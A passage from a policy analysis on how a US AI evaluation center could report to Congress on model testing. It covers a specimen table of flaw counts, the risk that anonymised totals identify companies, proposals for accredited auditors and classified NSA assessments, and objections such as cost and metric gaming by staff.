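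| Serious flaws found | 41 |
| Serious flaws fixed and retested | 32 |
| Serious flaws reported fixed but not retested | 5 |
| Serious flaws still open on the last day | 13: 7 agent hijacking, 5 jailbreaks, 1 biology |
| Serious flaws open for more than 90 days | 4 |
| Guidance | 3 drafts opened for comment, 2 documents completed |
| Developers following the Center's latest guidance | 4 of 6 |
| Staff time spent on this report | 9 months |

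A committee could learn from this page that the Center published 60% of the evaluations it finished, including 93% of those on downloaded models but only 43% of those that depended on a developer's access. Members could then ask about the 17 evaluations in the second group that were not published. They could also ask why developers released six of their 20 major models without a test beforehand, and which developer withdrew a model halfway through a test.

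The Center confirmed that developers had fixed 32 of 50 serious flaws, or 64%. The five unconfirmed repairs have their own line because a developer may believe it has fixed a flaw when a slightly modified attack would still work. Counting the withheld evaluations also avoids the missing-denominator problem.

The line on guidance draws on the House Science Committee's text of H.R. 9363, which would have the Center assess whether companies voluntarily follow standards and what stops those that don't. The bill would not require the Center to include these findings in its yearly report.

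### How a total can identify a company

The specimen lists a single open flaw in biology without naming the company, but readers could still work out which company it is. Suppose the Center has already published biology results for Alder, Birch, Cedar and Dogwood, with no open flaws. The flaw must then belong to Elm or Fir. If the published methods show that the Center tested Fir only on hacking, the flaw must be Elm's, and an attacker would know which model to try.

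Competitors can learn more because they know their own figures. A developer with x of the T flaws in a category knows that the others have T − x in total. Suppose only Alder and Birch sell agents, and Alder has four of the seven open hijacking flaws. Alder then knows that Birch has the other three.

To protect Elm, the Center would have to merge categories, because readers could work out a blank biology figure by subtracting the other two categories from the total (13 − 7 − 5 = 1). It could combine jailbreaks and biology into one group of six "safeguard" flaws, which might belong to several developers. Statistical agencies often refuse to publish a figure that comes from fewer than three companies, because with three, each company can work out only the sum of the other two. The Center could adopt the same minimum.

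Under that rule, the Center would also have to merge the hijacking flaws with the rest and publish only the total of 13 serious flaws. Grouping would therefore hide from readers that one of the flaws might help somebody make a biological weapon, which may be the most important fact in the report. That flaw belongs in the classified annex under Elm's name, and the Center should have warned the responsible agencies about it long before the report.

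If the Center published the breakdown by subject a year later, readers might still trace the biology flaw to Elm. By then, though, Elm would probably have fixed it or retired the model, so an attacker would gain little. Elm would still suffer some embarrassment, but that is a much weaker reason for secrecy. Combining several years into one total would hide Elm better, but it would also make it harder for the committees to see whether developers were improving.

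The real groups are as small as the invented one. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) names six companies in the White House accord: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. If their auditors published a combined count of serious flaws in consumer chatbots, readers would probably rule out Nvidia as a source, because it mainly sells chips.

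Because there are so few companies, the Center should promise anonymity only where it is needed. The number of models each developer offered for testing would be no use to an attacker, so the Center might as well publish it with the developer's name. If a figure concerns a dangerous unfixed flaw, the Center should combine it with other figures or keep it secret. An anonymous total that any well-informed reader can trace to a company is the worst choice, because the company loses its protection and the public still doesn't get a clear warning.

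### The Federation of American Scientists' proposals

In a September 2026 memo, the Federation of American Scientists proposes having private auditors do the testing. A nonprofit clearinghouse, overseen by the Center, would accredit the auditors and assign them to developers by lottery or rotation. Developers would pay into a common fund according to their size and the depth of the audit. The fund would pay auditors for the work they did, regardless of how much the developer had paid. The clearinghouse would publish audit results with sensitive material removed, along with "aggregate anonymized results".

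Joining would be voluntary, but the memo suggests that the government make an audit a condition of selling AI to federal agencies. If that condition drew in dozens of smaller developers, the clearinghouse could publish fairly detailed totals without identifying any developer. Adding auditors would not protect anonymity if only the few leading developers joined, because readers would still be guessing among the same few companies.

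Regulators could use the more detailed audit information for enforcement, but H.R. 9363 would forbid them to use what a company shares with the Center. A developer with a choice would probably prefer the Center's confidential tests, so the clearinghouse might attract few leading companies unless federal sales depended on it.

The memo puts the initial cost at about $180 million over three years, on top of a regular budget of around $85 million a year for the Center. The first year would include $12 million for the Center's new work on standards and oversight, more than its whole 2026 appropriation.

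The Council on Foreign Relations is skeptical of evaluation bodies funded by the industry. It compares them to the credit-rating agencies, which took money from the companies whose products they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. It also reports concerns that the public members of such a body's board can develop conflicts of interest too. The Federation of American Scientists makes the same complaint about credit ratings. The common fund and lottery it proposes would stop a developer from rewarding a friendly auditor, but the fund would still rely on fees from companies that could leave.

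The idea of assigning auditors has also failed before. After the financial crisis, Congress told the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to study creating a board that would assign credit raters, and the SEC decided against it. The memo concedes that NIST and the Center lack the SEC's tradition of independent oversight, and suggests that a new digital regulator should eventually take over the Center's role. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns more generally that a badly designed system could "do more to protect AI companies than people".

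A second memo, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), accepts that the cyber tests under the June executive order will stay secret. Its main concern is that the National Security Agency (NSA) both helps to write the secret standard and, on the memo's reading, decides which models meet it. The memo proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, run the tests and produce classified reports on whether a model exceeds the threshold on each standard, falls short of it or is "undetermined". The NSA's director would still make the final decision.

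The memo does not give this work to the Center because the Center is short of money and staff and lacks the standing of a national security agency. The research centers would report to the agencies that sponsor them. Congress could add a public count of the models the assessors placed above the threshold and the times the NSA's director disagreed. If the assessors placed eight models above it and the director designated only five, lawmakers would know to ask about the other three without learning what the threshold was.

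The second memo also argues, contrary to the usual view, that secrecy may discourage cooperation. Developers can't see what the secret tests measure or check that officials apply them equally, so some may decide that taking part isn't worth the trouble. Publishing more about the process could therefore persuade some companies to join, even if publishing bad scores drove others away.

### Objections to yearly reports

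The Center is so small that any reporting duty will take people away from testing. IFP puts the full cost of one technical employee at about $350,000 a year. At that rate, the specimen's nine months of staff time would cost about $260,000, or less than 2% of the roughly $15 million the Center has this year. The Center could reduce this cost by recording each evaluation in a register when the evaluation starts, so that staff could produce most of the yearly report by counting entries.

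Writing up individual evaluations takes far more work. The second memo from the Federation of American Scientists estimates that its testing program would need 38 to 58 staff-years annually, including six to ten for writing and delivering reports. With 15 to 30 evaluations a year, that comes to four or five months of writing for each one. The memo calls its estimate hypothetical, but even half as much would be a heavy burden. Officials need most of that writing anyway, because an agency can't use a test result it doesn't understand. Publication adds the work of preparing a public version, negotiating over company secrets and answering developers' comments. If Congress won't pay for this, the Center could begin with counts and agreement terms and publish a smaller number of full evaluations.

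People who report numbers are also tempted to improve them. A fixed definition of an evaluation would mostly stop the Center from inflating its count, but staff could still finish more tests by doing each one less carefully. IFP notes that evaluators have to read hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to find out, for example, whether the model failed because the question was flawed. A count of finished evaluations would not show the benefit of that reading.

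The share of flaws fixed is even easier to misuse. A lazy team that finds five easy flaws and gets them all fixed can report 100%. The team in the specimen faced 50 flaws and would report 64%, although it did far more for the public. It helps to publish the number of flaws next to the percentage and to define "serious" before the year begins. The Government Accountability Office could also pick ten evaluations at random from the register and compare them with the Center's records.

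These checks would not stop every form of gaming. Congress could reduce the temptation by using the figures to decide what to ask the Center, not to set its budget. It should also set the main measures in law. H.R. 9363 would let the Center choose its own metrics, so it could switch each year to measures that make it look good without having to manipulate any figures.

The last common objection is that nobody reads these reports. Congress asks agencies for thousands of them, and the first public figures on software flaws got very little attention. A page of totals about AI testing could easily be ignored too. Named results have a better chance of being read because customers, competitors and journalists have reasons to look them up. Some reports also become useful later, as when critics used the Pentagon's findings on the XM7 rifle to challenge the decision to test it less.

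Preparing the report could also prompt the Center to retest, since it would have to do so to fill in the line for "fixed and retested". But this works only if leaving a line empty has consequences, and the intelligence agencies seem to have faced none for answering "unknown" on software patches. Congress could require the Center's director to testify within 60 days of each report, as it once required of the head of CFIUS. A director who expected to answer questions in public would find it much harder to leave a line blank.
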